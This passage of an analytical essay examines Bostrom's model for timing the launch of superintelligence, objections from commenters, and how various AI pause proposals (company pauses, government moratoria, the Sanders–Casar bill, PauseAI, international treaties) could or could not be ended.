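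The omission matters because, when the initial risk is 20%, the tolerable chance of a permanent halt is four times as high on the impersonal view. Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between. Another commenter reran Bostrom's formula for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish person would do best to wait eight months, while these people would wait eleven years and could still expect to live about another thousand years.

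Häggström also doubted that people want what the model assumes. He thought that the average person, if asked what risk of death by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not accept even 1%. Bostrom considers how much people care about their families, but argues that this roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born or who wants humanity to continue.

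Häggström argued that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he was shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that we can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a surgeon's estimates help a patient decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on it without consent. A consent rule could prolong a pause for as long as most people said no. But a halt that lasts because most people want it is not a bad equilibrium, even if Bostrom would think them mistaken.

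### Does the model endorse killing 97% of people?

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone dies. A commenter argued that, on this reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse than the certain killing, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

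Bostrom replied that he never meant a 97% risk was acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models allow for other considerations, such as people valuing each extra year less than the one before. He also thought killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched.

He is right about what the 97% figure means, but the commenter's point does not depend on it. Under the timing formula, if the initial risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. Average life expectancy can be the same for a small chance of a very long life and a large chance of a moderately long one, and many people care about the difference.

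### How much longer would people live?

Commenters called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The cost of a permanent halt depends heavily on this figure. He calculates that if superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, launching now would beat never launching only if the risk were below 33%. In that case, the five-year pause that starts from a 20% risk would be worth taking with up to a 44% chance that it never ended, instead of up to 3.5%.

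Other adjustments can raise or lower the limit. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the 3.5% limit rises to about 15%. But if they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the five-year pause is never worthwhile at that level of risk. The 3.5% limit is therefore only as reliable as the guesses behind it about life after superintelligence.

Another commenter asked why everyone would get the treatment. If only a few thousand billionaires got it, average life expectancy would barely change. If one person in ten got it, the average would be 176 years, and the 97% threshold would fall to 77%. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who would benefit most.

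Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, that a person who has lived about seventy years gains little from living longer. Anyone who holds this view should want to wait much longer, because the young could lose a normal life and the old would gain little. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that old age seems worth less only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but not that people would value their ninth century as much as their first.

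### Benefits without superintelligence

The comparison between 40 years and 1,400 also depends on the assumption that medicine will make no great advance without superintelligence. One commenter called this a false dichotomy, arguing that narrower AI, which lacks the autonomy and generality of superintelligence, could bring very ambitious benefits and help people make wiser decisions about whether to go further. Another complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely biotechnology is to greatly extend life within the next few decades.

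Bostrom's paper says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive. But he doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. In the comments on the paper, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress, and took this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

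Even if narrower AI only halved the death rate from the start of the five-year pause, the tolerable chance of permanence for people now alive would rise from 3.5% to about 10%, mainly because fewer of them would die while waiting. On the impersonal view, narrower AI helps by making a world without superintelligence less of a loss. If such a world were worth half as much as a successful launch, instead of nothing, the tolerable chance at a 20% initial risk would rise from 14% to 31%.

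## Which pauses can be ended, and what pause advocates reply

The estimated 5% chance of a century-long halt applies to a global pause that governments enforce. Other pauses would be much easier to end. Bostrom describes three kinds, which differ mainly in who would have to act before development could resume.

### Three kinds of pause

A company that leads the field could stop by itself and use its lead for safety work. This kind of pause would end when a competitor caught up, without anyone having to decide to end it. The competitor might agree to stop too if the danger were clear enough, but as more companies reached the same level, one of them would eventually carry on. Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. However, the pause would be short. He wrote in February 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only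 a few months. If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, a three-month pause would reduce a 20% risk to about 19%.

A government moratorium can last longer than a voluntary pause, since it doesn't end when a competitor catches up. Officials or legislators have to lift it, and Bostrom sees a greater risk that they will leave it in place too long. A law could instead permit development once a system meets safety standards. He thinks such a law might be better than a ban in theory, but hard to write precisely enough. Foreign competition still limits how long one country is likely to hold back development.

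An enforced international prohibition removes that limit as well. Bostrom considers it the most likely of the three to become permanent, because it would stop AI development everywhere. He is more hopeful about a modest version. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

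His advice to move quickly to AGI and pause only just before deploying it assumes that researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study. Safety would then improve very fast for some weeks or months, fast for another year or so, moderately for several years, and very slowly after that. A pause that began then would deliver much of its safety benefit within two years. It would also be easy to end, since the system would already exist and its owners would be losing money by holding it back. But a company that had raced to get there would probably have rivals close behind, and the system might escape or be stolen while researchers studied it. Anyone who thinks these problems are likely should want to pause earlier.

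### Where a pause could get stuck

Critics often warn that a pause would lead to a surveillance state. Barnett made this argument in 2023, and also feared that the damage would outlast the pause, just as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, made the same argument at a November 2026 panel discussion with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Hendrycks wanted an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models and would use the time to make them more secure. Hodak said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance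 state".

The amount of surveillance needed depends on how long the pause lasts. Frontier training now happens in huge data centres that are hard to hide. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that their chips also come from a very specific supply chain. Inspectors could monitor these data centres without monitoring people's homes.

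But algorithms keep improving, and research on them is harder to monitor. Barnett cited an estimate, from image recognition, that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every nine months. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in five years and about ten in ten years. Progress would probably be slower if large experiments were illegal, but the number of chips needed would still fall. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a very long halt, suggested that nobody should own more than eight of 2024's best chips without international monitoring. Hodak's objection is therefore strong against a thirty-year pause, though weak against a two-year one.

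*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, who studied past cases of restraint at AI Impacts, disputes the claim that holding back a technology requires a police state. Heninger argued that bans and crushing regulations have stopped progress in one industry while the rest of society carried on as before. This is a good answer to that claim, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a country can keep its ban on nuclear power even if its neighbour builds reactors, and might not be able to keep a ban on superintelligence if its neighbour develops it.

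Carlsmith gives a different reason why a pause might need less force. Suppose a country believes that the chance of extinction is 50% if it rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too. But if the rival goes slowly, rushing would raise the chance from 10% to 50%, so the country has its own reason to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Inspectors would then mainly have to reassure each side that the other had not started rushing. Such a pause might also be easier to end, because the reason for holding back weakens as safety research makes AI less dangerous.

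This works only if both governments believe in the danger, and Carlsmith says some may not. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A pause could also become a civilian ban with an exemption for national security. Bostrom expects that this would push AI work into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. This arrangement could last, because the exempt agencies would have good reason to keep everyone else out. Bostrom accepts that an international agreement might avoid this problem if it covered all new frontier systems, including those built by governments, and was effectively verified, but he thinks this kind of agreement is the most likely to become permanent.

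Without tight enforcement, development might continue only in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states. Advocates often reply that they want a mutual pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the opponent keeps complaining that China would race ahead, and the supporter keeps explaining that China would pause too. The supporter concedes that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

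Somebody would probably still build superintelligence if a pause exempted militaries or relied on a treaty that could be evaded. Both flaws are reasons to doubt that a pause would make people safer, but only a surveillance state could prevent superintelligence permanently.

### What the proposals say about ending

Few of the best-known proposals would end by default.

| Proposal | Who can end the halt | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
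|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | The companies, or governments if they step in | Shared safety rules, with outside auditors | Companies can resume after six months, but a government moratorium has no end date |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | It continues |
| PauseAI's proposal | An international agency | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | It continues |
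| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | The member states | Whatever persuades them | It continues |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause on advanced AI | A new federal department | Its rules and reviews are in place | It continues |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban on superintelligence | Congress, by repealing it | None, since the ban is permanent | It continues |
| Sanders's data centre bill | Congress, by passing another law | The new law protects the public from AI | It continues |
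| Irving's company pause | The company | Whether other companies stop too | Training resumes |

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, during which companies and outside experts were to write safety rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the companies didn't stop quickly, the letter wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", but it did not specify how long that moratorium should last. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted the call for a moratorium in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Neither the companies nor the governments imposed a pause.

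The 2025 statement does not specify who decides whether there is scientific consensus or public support, so a determined minority of scientists could keep the ban in place by continuing to disagree.

Neither the letter nor the statement includes an answer to the worry that a halt might never end. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, offers a partial one in his own work, which is to build only narrower or less autonomous "tool AI". If tool AI brought many of the same benefits, people would give up less in a permanent halt, though such a halt would be no less likely. Carlsmith suspects they would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

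PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in May 2023, wants an indefinite international pause until developers can guarantee safety and the public has democratic control, according to the Longterm Wiki. Under its proposal, an international agency would approve large training runs, so developers would have a body to apply to for permission. But Barnett doubted that anyone could meet a standard like a safety guarantee within decades.

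Yudkowsky and Soares have a plan for what comes after their treaty. Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. If that means engineering embryos, the team would need at least two decades to grow up. The plan answers the objection on the impersonal view, but someone who is seventy now may not live to see the pause end.

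The bill from Bernie Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and review processes. That condition depends on administrative work, so it is much easier to meet than a requirement to show that AI is safe. But the summary gives no deadline, so a president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without a head, and Congress could do so by denying it funding.

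The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models have. So the pause could end on schedule while frontier AI stayed illegal. In practice, forty-one of the hundred senators could block a repeal.

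Some people who favour a pause reject the bill for this reason. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Some of the bill's supporters may not want a permanent ban either. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill as a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

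Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Congress struggles to pass any law on AI, and the moratorium would give anyone who simply dislikes data centres a good reason to block the law that would end it.

### End dates, safety tests and approval in stages

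An automatic end date is the simplest protection against a permanent pause, but the pause then ends regardless of how the research is going. A five-year pause meant to cut a 20% risk to 6.6% would end on the same day even if the research cut the risk by only 5% a year, leaving it at 15.5%.

A law could instead let the pause lapse unless legislators vote to renew it. The American ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004. But Congress kept extending its three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, passed in 1998, and made it permanent in 2016. If an AI pause needed a new vote every two years, and each vote had an 80% chance of passing, the pause would have about one chance in 56,000 of lasting a century. If each vote had a 95% chance of passing, the pause would have an 8% chance of lasting that long. A renewal rule therefore works well for ending a pause that people have stopped wanting,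 but much less well if legislators renew it out of habit.

A safety test has the opposite weakness, because it's possible that no system will ever pass it. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the chance that a system fails a test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten. A regulator would need 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the risk is below 10%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. Better tests would reduce the number of passes needed, but no number of passes would provide the guarantee PauseAI wants.

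Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Many proposals concentrate on red-lighting and leave green-lighting for later. He finds this understandable, because an international body that approved new systems might need access to each country's algorithms and other secrets, and it could concentrate a great deal of power. A plain halt is easier to set up because it postpones these problems, but postponing them also makes it harder to end.

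Carlsmith would prefer to require separate approval for each new level of capability, with a standard that regulators could adjust if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up. He doubts that a plain halt could last for decades, because governments change and too many people could break it. He also warns against absolute standards such as a formal proof of safety, since people keep dying and other dangers continue during a pause.

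He suggests continuing the pause for another year only if that would reduce the AI risk by more than the yearly risk from waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1%. Suppose again that the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. The pause should then end after seven or eight years if only people now alive count, and after sixteen or seventeen if only the survival of civilisation counts. Bostrom's formula would end it after about three years, mainly because it uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, more than three times the current rate. Regulators could not measure the risk this precisely, but the rule at least gives them a reason to stop waiting.

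Carlsmith still wants governments to build the means of stopping AI, even if they never use them. He argues that people who oppose all restraint have in effect planned to die in any scenario where only restraint would save humanity. This is a fair reply to wolajacy, who opposes even a short pause, but not to Bostrom, who recommends one.

The company pause that Geoffrey Irving defends, which ends if others do not follow, avoids most of these difficulties. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. If everyone waits to be sure of that, nobody stops, and a company that pauses first could break the deadlock. If no one followed, the pause would set the company back a few months. But if every company joined, there would be no holdout to trigger the end of the pause, so the companies should agree on another exit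 condition before they stop.

### Questions to ask of any pause proposal

1. Who can end the pause, and how many votes would that take?
2. What happens if the deadline passes and nobody does anything?
3. What evidence would be enough to resume, and could any existing test provide it?
4. Would any other rule keep frontier AI illegal after the pause ends?
5. Can researchers still do safety work on advanced systems in the meantime?
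6. Does the pause bind armed forces and intelligence agencies?
7. How many chips can someone own before inspectors take an interest, and how low would that number have to go after ten years?
8. Do the people who decide when to resume lose anything if the pause drags on?
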